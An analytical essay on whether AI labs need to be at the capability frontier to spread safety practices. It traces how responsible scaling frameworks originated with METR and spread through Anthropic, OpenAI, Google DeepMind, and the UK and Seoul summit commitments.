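# Whether an AI lab must stay at the frontier to spread safety practices across the industry

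## The claim that safety practices spread only from leading labs, and how to test it

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. The frontier is this group of models at a given date, together with the labs that build them. The leader is the lab with the most capable model. A near-frontier lab, whose best model trails the leader's by months rather than years, also counts as part of the frontier.

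A safety practice is anything a developer does or publishes to reduce severe risk, such as a test for dangerous abilities, a filter on questions about weapons, a public report or a review by outsiders. The best-known practice is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will test for and limit catastrophic risks. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer has to guard it more closely against misuse and theft.

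Some developers, especially Anthropic, argue that a lab that cares about safety has to build models about as capable as anyone's, because rivals and governments copy only the leading labs. Anthropic's founders think the technology could be catastrophic, and the spread of good practices is a large part of their justification for building it anyway, in competition with other labs. If practices spread just as well from labs further back, or from people with no model, that part of the justification fails.

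### What Anthropic has claimed

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's early statement of its strategy, is mostly an argument about research. It gave four reasons for studying large models. The most serious problems may only appear in systems near human level. Some safety methods only work on large models, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Researchers need to see how a method changes as models grow. And if future models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce compelling evidence of the danger. Renting access to someone else's model would not be enough, because much of this research requires retraining a model or examining its internals.

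None of that requires the lead. Anthropic's stated worry was that too much caution would leave careful researchers with systems "far behind the frontier".

Anthropic's essay gives only a few lines to influence over other labs. If safety turned out to be hard but solvable, Anthropic would "find and propagate safe ways to train powerful AI systems". If it turned out to be close to impossible, Anthropic would gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they could act. The company didn't explain how it would get other labs to adopt safe methods. In *Anthropic*, a page of public notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak asks whether other labs will take any notice of safety work Anthropic publishes, and why they would.

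Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a "race to the top" in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He meant competition that pushes labs to improve their safeguards instead of weakening them. His main example was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. An Anthropic team worked on it for three or four years with no immediate commercial use and published the results. Other companies then started their own teams, some because the work inspired them and some because "no one wants to look like the irresponsible actor". Amodei also tried to nudge other employers by asking people who joined Anthropic for the interpretability work to tell the places they had turned down why. Once rivals catch up, Anthropic loses its advantage and has to invent something new, which he saw as the system working.

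Amodei gave the same account of safety frameworks. Fortune (2025) reported that he contrasted this with a "race to the bottom", in which companies rush out products without minding the risks, and said Anthropic published the first scaling policy partly to set an example. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he claimed that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. He then qualified this, saying, "Not always. Sometimes they do something great and we follow them."

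These accounts show what the claim is, but they are weak evidence that it is true because they come from a chief executive describing his own company's influence. In the interpretability example, Amodei did not name any company that copied the work or give a date.

The most careful statement came later. Anthropic (2026), in a February post announcing a rewrite of its scaling policy, listed four ways in which it had hoped the original policy would work:

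1. Inside the company, the policy would be a forcing function. Staff would have to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching a model, and so would build them faster.
2. Outside it, the policy would start a race to the top. Other companies would write similar policies, which might in time become voluntary industry standards or feed into law.
3. Capability thresholds would create more consensus about risks. On reaching one, Anthropic would put its own safeguards in place and use what it had learned to press other companies and governments to do the same.
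4. At still higher levels of capability, where one company could not manage the safeguards alone, governments would by then see the danger and help to coordinate.

Only the race to the top is a claim that labs copy each other. The forcing function would work just as well if no rival read the policy. The hopes for consensus and coordination depend on evidence and on governments. In 2026, Anthropic judged that the forcing function and the race to the top had worked, but that its hopes for consensus and coordination were largely unmet.

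### How a frontier position might give influence

Why would capability matter to any of this? There are at least six possible routes, and they do not all need the same position.

A company that doesn't want to adopt a safeguard can object that it is too expensive or will spoil the product. A competitor can answer this objection by running the safeguard and keeping its customers. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later described the costs to the company as "reasonable", without giving a figure. A demonstration like this requires a near-frontier model, since a weak model has little dangerous knowledge to block, but the lab doesn't have to be in the lead. The runner-up may even be the more convincing example, because a leader's customers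 may tolerate a little annoyance when they have no better alternative. However, a company can't demonstrate a safeguard that it can't implement. Anthropic now thinks the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, and cites the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Competition for customers works in a similar way. A buyer who prefers the safer product still wants a good one, so the lab's product has to be competitive. Competition for staff depends less on being at the frontier. Anthropic's interpretability team did its early work while the company had no public product. Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it then. Researchers joined for the research, and probably also for the large models they could do it on, so a lab competing for staff needs a model near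 the frontier, though perhaps not one for sale.

The best argument for holding the lead is that whoever first trains a model with a new dangerous ability sees it first and can warn everyone else. But the head start is limited, because a lab a few months behind will soon see the same thing, and outsiders can too if a lab gives them access. (Amodei mentioned testing agreements with the American and British government institutes in the 2024 interview.) The evidence has also been less clear than Anthropic expected. Its models came close to thresholds without clearly passing them. In biology, they now pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can't confidently say the risk is low, but the results don't show that it is high either. Slower laboratory studies finish after stronger models have come out. Seeing ambiguous results first is still useful, but less so than the 2023 plan assumed.

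It is harder to tell how close to the frontier a lab must be to have a voice with governments. Officials presumably want to hear from the several companies whose products worry them, so a near-frontier position looks sufficient. But having a voice may not achieve much. Anthropic was a frontier lab in February 2026 when it complained that discussions of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction" at the federal level in the United States.

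Finally, a lab can spread safety practices by helping to write laws and industry standards. Drafters want a text to start from, which anyone can write, including a university or a charity. They also want advice from people who have run the procedure on a dangerous model and know which parts fail. That experience has to come from a frontier lab, but any frontier lab can provide it, so a particular lab doesn't need to be at the frontier itself unless the body writing the rules admits only frontier labs as members.

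Being in the lead therefore matters for only one of the six routes, evidence, where it gives a lab more time. A near-frontier model is enough for the cost and customer routes, and probably for getting governments to listen. Recruiting and drafting may not require even a near-frontier model.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that a careful lab has to stay at the frontier could mean quite different things.

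The leader-only claim is that labs and governments copy only the lab with the best model. The frontier-only claim is that a practice can spread from any lab in the leading group but from nowhere else. The better-odds claim is that being at the frontier makes others more likely to adopt a lab's practices but isn't necessary.

If even one safety practice began at a lab in second or fifth place and others then copied it, the claim that such practices spread only from the leader is false. To disprove the broader claim that they spread only from frontier labs, it would be enough to find one practice that frontier labs took up from a lab well behind them or from someone who builds no models.

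The better-odds claim is the most plausible of the three and the hardest to test. Testing it requires comparing how often practices spread from frontier labs with how often they spread from elsewhere. The comparison has to include practices that a leading lab introduced and nobody copied, which are easy to miss because nobody writes about them. Raw totals can also mislead. Frontier labs invent more practices than anyone else because they have more dangerous models and more staff working on their risks, so most of the practices that spread would come from them even if their position gave them no advantage. A handful of cases can't settle a question about rates, but they can show which routes of influence led other labs to adopt a practice.

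The claim also depends on which labs count as near the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its table from mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 155.1, Meta's Muse Spark 154.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max 153.2 and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta 148.9. At that rate, and ignoring some wide error bars, Google and Meta were between five and six months behind OpenAI, Alibaba about seven and xAI between ten and eleven. If "frontier" includes all five labs, the claim that safety practices spread only from the frontier is a weak one, so the size of a lab's gap is more informative than the label.

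### How long anyone leads

The index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, is also relevant to the claim that safety practices spread only from leading labs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped it for 352 days from March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times. The median stay at the top in that period was about seven weeks, and no model stayed there for 100 days.

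According to Amodei, rivals took up to a few months to follow Anthropic's scaling policy. If labs copied only the leader, the leader would usually lose its place before they finished drafting their own policies.

That would be close to decisive if all 17 changes had put a different lab in the lead, but not all of them did. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* took the count as a sign of much fiercer competition, which is partly fair, but Epoch counts models, and OpenAI's models often overtook each other. Its o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI led for over six months, which is long enough for other labs to copy it. OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro also led in succession from June into October 2025.

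The small margins are a bigger problem for the claim. Epoch counts any higher score as a change at the top, even when the difference is well within the error bars. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, putting an Anthropic model in the lead for the first time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Epoch's later table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. It is hard to see how rivals could copy a lab for being the leader when Epoch can't say for certain which lab that is.

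Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, in the middle of the year that GPT-4 led the index, and other companies' models led for most of the next three years. Anthropic says it influenced the industry during this period, so either its account is wrong or safety practices don't spread only from leading labs. The index covers only models with enough public test results, so a lab could have been ahead with an unreleased model, but rivals can hardly defer to a lead they don't know about.

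Anthropic never claims in its texts that safety practices spread only from leading labs. It argues for being close to the frontier, whereas that claim would justify releasing a model that beats everyone else's.

### Whether the frontier changes the lab

Critics focus on that last step. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, collects recollections of what Anthropic's leaders told people in the early years. Two early investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, came away believing that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled coming away from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 with a more detailed understanding, that Anthropic would build frontier models for research, release only the second-best, and wait for someone else to advance the frontier. The first two generations of Claude fit that description.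 Claude 3 Opus, by Anthropic's own account, advanced the frontier, and later releases have done so routinely. Some employees replied that holding back had been a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. The recollections are second-hand and there is no document to check them against, but several people formed the same impression independently.

The post explains its complaint by arguing that frontier models cost a great deal, the money comes from investors, and investors want a company that wins. It quotes Amodei conceding, in a message about raising money in the Gulf, that the prospect of future funding can give investors "some soft power" over a company. Matuschak's notes argue more generally that founders, funders and employees all face strong incentives to accelerate, and that the 2023 essay never explains how Anthropic would resist them. Dubach adds in *Two Anthropics*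 that the faster a lab scales, the more its case for safety depends on rivals copying it, and that rivals have less reason to copy a company that is taking their customers. But Amodei's theory is that rivals copy because they are competing, so losing customers could also give them more reason to copy.

Anthropic acknowledges the problem. The 2023 essay calls it a "difficult trade-off", but the company argued that leaving careful researchers with obsolete systems would be worse. Amodei can also point to the first Claude, which he says Anthropic delayed by about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to set off a race. He says the delay had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic also argues that the market will build powerful AI with or without it, so a careful lab does most good by working on the risks from inside the industry.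 Its scaling policy was meant to hold the company to that aim.

Anthropic's delay is the best evidence of good faith in the dispute, but it is also a problem for the theory of influence. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the race began, and Anthropic's restraint changed nobody's behaviour, perhaps because hardly anybody outside could see it. That favours being visible, which a lab can achieve with a near-frontier product. The reported second-best policy would have given Anthropic that visibility. The critics' complaint about Claude 3 Opus is strong if a lab in second place can spread its practices about as well as the leader, because Anthropic could then have kept most of its influence without ever advancing the frontier. The complaint is much weaker if being in the lead adds a lot of influence.

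### Five questions for each case

To find out, one has to look at particular practices and ask the same things about each.

1. Who started it? The origin may be a lab, but it may also be a government, a charity or a group of academics, and the company that made a practice famous is not always the one that thought of it.
2. Where did that actor stand in capability at the time? The date matters, since Anthropic in September 2023 and Anthropic in June 2026 held very different positions. Epoch's index gives a rough answer in months behind the leader.
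3. Who adopted the practice, and how long afterwards? A rival that publishes something similar within weeks was probably working on it already. A gap of several years leaves room for plenty of other explanations.
4. What else was pushing the adopters? A common cause is an outside pressure, such as a summit deadline or a law, that leads several labs to adopt the same practice without one copying another. Dubach suspects this of the safety frameworks themselves: large labs under similar regulatory pressure may have arrived at similar documents, which makes the race to the top harder to disprove than it looks. The useful check is whether anyone moved before the pressure arrived, or did more than it required.
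5. Did conduct change, or only documents? A published policy is cheap. A filter that turns away paying customers, a delayed release or an outsider with the power to embarrass the company costs something, and a lab that accepts the cost has adopted the practice in a way that a lab with a similar PDF has not.

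## The first three safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic's leaders often cite the company's safety framework as a practice that spread. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Although that order fits a race to the top, Anthropic got the idea from someone else, and in autumn 2023 the British government was asking all three companies for much the same kind of document.

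### How a safety framework works

Anthropic's original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on American rules for handling dangerous germs in laboratories. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic put Claude 2, then its best public model, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. The next level up was ASL-3.

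Anthropic first named an ability, in this case autonomous replication, which would let a model gather resources and keep itself running in the real world without human help. It then set a test for early signs of this ability. An appendix to the policy listed tasks that such a model would have to manage, and a model with an overall success rate of 50% on them counted as ASL-3.

Staff had to run the tests whenever a model's "effective compute" rose fourfold, even in the middle of training. Effective compute is the computing power it would have taken to train the model without any improvement in methods. Staff also had to run the tests every three months to check whether fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or new tools had made a model more dangerous.

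A model might become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic aimed to have its tests trigger while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level.

Once a model set off the alarm, Anthropic had to apply safeguards it had written down in advance. It could continue training the model only if it protected the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and a hostile state could not do so without significant expense. To use the model, even internally, Anthropic also needed automatic detection of misuse and logs going back at least 30 days. Leading experts also had to have spent many dozens of hours on each topic trying and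 failing to get the model to help cause a catastrophe.

If the security measures weren't ready, training would stop while Anthropic investigated. After a false alarm, staff could write better tests and resume training. If the model was close to the threshold, training would have to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and its executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

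A model could also reach ASL-3 by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack, above what search engines and textbooks already allow. This threshold had no pass mark. Anthropic was still developing the tests with outside experts and called them "fundamentally difficult". The replication threshold was much more exact, and Anthropic had consulted a group that specialised in such tests when drawing them up.

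### Where the idea came from

That group was ARC Evals, now an independent non-profit called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and trains no frontier models of its own. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared on 26 September, a week after Anthropic's policy. But Anthropic wrote in its acknowledgements that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked the group for substantial advice. Its announcement also credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework. Companies seldom give away credit for something that makes them look good, so this is strong evidence that the idea came from METR. METR also claims the idea as its own in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

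METR's 2023 text sets out the general form of a safety framework. A developer should state which abilities would be too dangerous for its current protections, what protections it would then need, and how it would test for those abilities. It should also say whether it is prepared to pause, and it should let outsiders check that it keeps its commitments. METR also published sample wording for each part, which any company could borrow.

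METR clearly meant the idea to spread. It wrote that it had been consulting "several parties", and its footnote to that phrase cited Anthropic's post, a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. It thought more than one developer could realistically adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. So someone other than Anthropic was already trying to recruit more adopters before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had published a framework.

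METR started the practice without a model of its own, and a frontier lab adopted it. This is enough to refute the frontier-only claim. However, METR did have access to frontier models, and had already worked with Anthropic to test a model similar to Claude 2 for autonomous abilities. Someone without that experience might have written a much less usable plan. But a lab can give such access to any outsider it trusts, even one that builds no models.

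But METR needed the labs, because a promise to stop training means nothing unless it comes from a company that trains large models. METR described the policies as a first step for labs worried about safety. It hoped that regulators would later draw on what the labs learned by following them, so it needed a lab to adopt a policy first.

### Anthropic's position in September 2023

The lab that went first was not the leader. OpenAI's GPT-4 was top of Epoch AI's index throughout that autumn.

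Anthropic's distance from the frontier is harder to measure. When it published its policy, GPT-4 was six months old, and Anthropic did not release a model that scored higher until Claude 3 Opus the following February. By that measure Anthropic was nearly a year behind, which only just counts as near the frontier. The measure may exaggerate the gap, because a lab that has almost caught up still counts as behind until it releases a better model. Anthropic may also have had stronger models that it had not released.

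Other evidence about Anthropic's position is weaker. Anthropic grouped Claude 2 with "similar frontier models" from other companies, but that was its own assessment. Governments did treat Anthropic as a leading developer. It joined other companies in making safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. In October, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI answered the British government's request for safety policies, according to LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023). Officials may choose companies for their size or fame as well as for their models, so this mostly shows that Anthropic didn't need to be in the lead for governments to listen to it.

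OpenAI, the next lab to publish a framework, had the lead. If it was copying Anthropic, it was copying a lab some way behind it.

### How the three frameworks compare

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* have the same basic structure as Anthropic's policy, though the details vary a good deal. All three companies named dangerous abilities and planned tests to give early warning of them. They tied the results to better security and tighter controls on use, and said they would hold back if the safeguards weren't ready.

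| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 19 September 2023 | 18 December 2023, as a beta | 17 May 2024, as version 1.0 |
| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels | Low, medium, high or critical in each category | Seven Critical Capability Levels |
| Dangers covered | Weapons and cyber misuse; autonomous replication | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological attacks; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
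| When to test | Every 4x in effective compute and every 3 months | Every 2x in effective compute or after a major breakthrough | Aim of every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning |
| If safeguards are missing | Pause training or delay release | No release above medium; no further development above high | Hold release or development, or take other steps such as more precise tests |
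| Oversight | Board approves changes to the policy | Chief executive or a delegate decides; board can overrule | No decision-maker named |

OpenAI planned to score each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. The limits on release and development in the table apply to the score with safeguards, so a model with very dangerous knowledge could still be released if the safeguards worked. OpenAI also set a higher threshold than Anthropic for stopping development. Anthropic would stop training a model at ASL-3 if its security wasn't good enough. OpenAI's "high" level for biological weapons describes a similar danger, a model that could help someone with only basic training make such a weapon. OpenAI promised to tighten security at that level, but to halt development only at the "critical" level.

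Google DeepMind set its thresholds at the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in severe harm. One threshold was the ability to speed up progress in AI research by a factor of about three. Google DeepMind also drew up graded levels of security and of controls on use, but left the decision about which safeguards went with which threshold to a later version. Its framework therefore mostly lacked the central step in Anthropic's policy, where a particular result triggers a particular set of safeguards.

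The similarities between the frameworks do not prove that the labs copied one another. Google DeepMind's plan to test at multiples of effective compute and every three months, with a safety margin in between, is so close to Anthropic's that coincidence is unlikely. But either company could have got such details from METR, which had advised Anthropic and was offering sample wording to everyone. Self-replication, METR's speciality, appears in all three frameworks, but this is even weaker evidence of copying because, as METR noted, several companies had already promised the White House that they would test for it.

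### What the adopters said about their sources

OpenAI acknowledged its sources in one sentence, recognising other organisations for contributing, "for example, via publishing Responsible Scaling Policies". The wording fits Anthropic, the only company that had published a detailed policy of this kind, but the sentence links to METR's post. OpenAI also presented the framework as another way of meeting its commitments to the White House.

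Aleksander Madry of OpenAI described the framework while the company was still writing it, in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website. He presented it as a summary of what OpenAI itself had learned about developing and releasing models safely, and said the company was also building a Preparedness team.

Google DeepMind gave more credit to others. In a footnote, it listed the British government's guidance, METR's post, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework, in that order, and it separately thanked METR for its expertise. Three of the lab's leaders, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), gave a shorter account in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. They wrote that the framework built on their own research into dangerous capabilities and followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling". They didn't mention Anthropic, and the name they used for the approach was the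 British government's.

These acknowledgements show that people at Google DeepMind had read Anthropic's policy and that people at OpenAI knew of the idea behind it. They don't show that either lab would have done nothing without the policy. The best testimony would be a statement from someone at one of these labs that Anthropic's policy got the work started, but neither Madry's description nor the Google DeepMind announcement says that.

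### The British government's request

The main rival explanation is that the frameworks had a common cause. Donelan asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the international AI safety summit that Britain was hosting at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request covered nine areas. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists "responsible capability scaling" first, and describes it as a framework for managing risk as models grow more capable.

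The UK Government published its own guidance on the nine areas the same day. It wrote the guidance for the few organisations at the cutting edge, and said that responsible capability scaling was not designed for less capable systems.

OpenAI wrote an update for the summit five weeks after Anthropic's policy came out. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI governance documents, dates the update to 26 October and records that it described the Preparedness Framework as in development. OpenAI could have read Anthropic's policy and started work in that time, but it also had to give the British government some kind of answer by then, and that deadline explains the timing more simply.

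The timing of Google DeepMind's framework looks similar. It came out a week before the next summit, in Seoul, where the lab planned to discuss it, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an outside reader hoped the lab had rushed to publish before the summit and would soon publish something stronger.

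But the summits can't be the whole explanation. Six companies answered the British request, but METR counted only three companies with detailed policies before the Seoul summit. Anthropic already had a framework when the request was made, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote theirs before Seoul. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft wrote theirs later. OpenAI also missed the request's deadline, finishing its framework about six weeks after Bletchley. If the request had been enough by itself, all six companies should have had frameworks by the spring of 2024.

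The same comparison also weakens the case for Anthropic's influence. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could read its policy as easily as OpenAI could, but they published nothing comparable for more than a year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more receptive to both influences, probably because they were already more worried about catastrophic risks and had staff working on them. OpenAI was building its Preparedness team, and Google DeepMind had its own research on testing for dangerous capabilities and help from METR.

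The British request wasn't independent of METR or Anthropic either. Donelan was discussing responsible scaling in public by 26 September, when METR cited her speech. The UK Government also drew up its guidance with companies, research institutes and civil society groups, so its officials may have passed on METR's idea and perhaps parts of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic in turn named policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States among its inspirations. The distinction between labs copying Anthropic and responding to the government is therefore a little artificial, because the government may have helped spread the idea.

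### How much credit Anthropic can claim

Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its policy "did encourage" others to adopt somewhat similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both done so "within a few months". The only evidence it offered for this influence was that the other two companies adopted their standards afterward. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight, which is longer than "a few months" usually means.

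The case that Anthropic's policy influenced other labs is stronger for Google DeepMind than for OpenAI, even though Google DeepMind took longer to publish its own framework. Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's policy by name, and its testing schedule closely resembles Anthropic's. The case for OpenAI is weak. It would probably have published something similar within a year or so even if Anthropic had published nothing, because METR was promoting the idea, the British government was asking about it, and OpenAI had promises to the White House to keep.

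Still, Anthropic could promise to stop training its own models under set conditions, which METR and the British government could not. By publishing a complete policy with that promise, it made it hard for any rival to argue that no serious company would accept such terms. This probably led other labs to publish their frameworks sooner and make them more specific. Only a lab with a good enough model could make such a promise matter, but Anthropic did so while nearly a year behind GPT-4.

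### Whether the labs changed what they did

The frameworks required little of the labs at first. Anthropic assured customers that its policy would not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt its products. Dragan and colleagues thought present models could not pose the risks that Google DeepMind's framework covered, and gave the company until early 2025 to implement it. OpenAI filled its scorecard with sample tests that had the letter X in place of numbers. In the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader complained that OpenAI claimed to be adopting the framework immediately when it was unclear what the company was doing.

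In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies that the six companies gave in answer to the British government with the 42 practices in its guidance, and found that they also fell short.

The labs did more testing. In May 2024, Anthropic published a report on Claude 3 Opus's test results under its policy. Google DeepMind developed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities and tried them on its own models. According to METR, OpenAI later rated its o1-preview model a medium risk because it could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats. Some of this testing would have happened anyway, since Anthropic had tested a model like Claude 2 for dangerous biological knowledge before it had any policy.

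None of these results required a lab to give anything up. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a medium-risk model, and Anthropic did not switch on its ASL-3 safeguards until May 2025.

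## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the nine frameworks that followed

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies promised to publish their own if they had not already done so. The British and South Korean governments, which were hosting an AI summit in Seoul that day, had secured the promise, known as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The deadline was the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

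Nine more companies later published frameworks. Because two governments had asked for these frameworks and set a deadline, their adoption is a good test of whether labs were copying each other or responding to a common cause.

### What the companies promised

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the sixteen companies. Seven were large American developers or their owners: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, most of which were some way from the frontier. The chipmaker NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers Minimax and 01.AI joined later. According to the update history of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the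 UK government added these four to that official page on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight parts. Companies had to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, explain how they chose them, and give examples. They also had to describe their safeguards and what they would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining parts cover responsibilities inside the company, openness with the public, and the role of outsiders in checking the company's work.

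The commitments were voluntary, and a company that failed to publish a framework faced no penalty. A company could change its approach later if it publicly explained why. The duties applied only to "frontier AI", which the text defined as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A signatory with a weaker model could argue that most of the promises did not yet apply to it, although it had still promised to publish a framework.

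### Twelve frameworks by date

In December 2025, METR listed twelve companies with published frameworks. The table counts days from 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened.

| Company | Framework published | Months after Anthropic | Days before or after Paris | Signed the commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 0 | 510 before | May 2024 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 3.0 | 420 before | May 2024 |
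| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 7.9 | 269 before | May 2024 |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 8.9 | 238 before | May 2024 |
| Magic | July 2024 | About 10 | 194 to 224 before | Later |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 16.5 | 7 before | May 2024 |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | 16.6 | 4 before | May 2024 |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | 16.7 | 1 before | May 2024 |
| Cohere | February 2025 | About 17 | Exact day uncertain | May 2024 |
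| Microsoft | By March 2025 | About 17 | Exact day uncertain | May 2024 |
| NVIDIA | 17 February 2025 | 16.9 | 7 after | Later |
| xAI | 20 February 2025, as a draft | 17.0 | 10 after | May 2024 |

Some of these dates are more certain than others. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, gives exact dates for Google DeepMind, Naver, G42, Amazon and NVIDIA. Meta announced its framework on 3 February, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives the month for Magic. The table's dates for Cohere and xAI come from the file names of documents METR linked to in March 2025. Microsoft had probably published by 19 February, because The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, criticised its risk thresholds in a press release that day.

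NVIDIA may have published its framework some days after the date on the document, though this would not change the overall pattern. METR's online index of frameworks at one point included xAI's draft of 20 February but still listed NVIDIA among the companies yet to publish.

METR's list had the same twelve names in March and December 2025. Most changes since then have been new versions of existing frameworks. *Silent Revision* records a new version from xAI on 30 December 2025 and one from Google DeepMind on 17 April 2026. METR's *Published company policies*, a later index, lists version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Companies that publish a first framework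 now may be doing so because a law requires it, so they are less useful for testing whether labs copy each other voluntarily.

### Whether the companies were copying or meeting a deadline

If companies had been copying Anthropic, or whichever lab was in the lead, their frameworks should have appeared gradually from September 2023, with the keenest companies publishing within months and the more reluctant over the following years. They would have had no particular reason to stop in February 2025. If the deadline drove them, most should have published around the time of the Paris summit.

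The publication dates fit the deadline much better. Of the eleven frameworks other than Anthropic's on METR's December 2025 list, four came out by July 2024, none in the following six months, and at least six in February 2025, or seven if Microsoft published then. METR added no new company for the rest of the year. Google DeepMind also published the second version of its framework on 4 February, six days before the summit. If the eleven frameworks had been spread evenly over the 27 months between Anthropic's policy and METR's list, one would have come out about every two and a half months.

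Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are a more direct comparison, because Anthropic's example and the British request of 2023 had not been enough to make them publish a framework. In Seoul they signed a promise to publish one by a set date, and all three met the deadline, Meta by a week and Amazon by a day. It is hard to explain that timing by Anthropic's example alone.

But a publication date doesn't show when a company decided to write its framework. A framework can take months to write, and a company that had decided in 2023 to copy Anthropic might have held its version back for the summit, where it would get more attention. The dates show that the deadline affected when companies published, but they are weaker evidence about why companies were willing to write a framework at all.

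A more serious difficulty is that the governments had borrowed the idea. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes the Seoul commitments as drawing inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Like those frameworks, the commitments required signatories to set thresholds, tie safeguards to them and be ready to stop. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the commitments as a way to spread practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". If the labs' example persuaded the governments, and the governments then persuaded everyone else, the dates would cluster around the summit in the same way.

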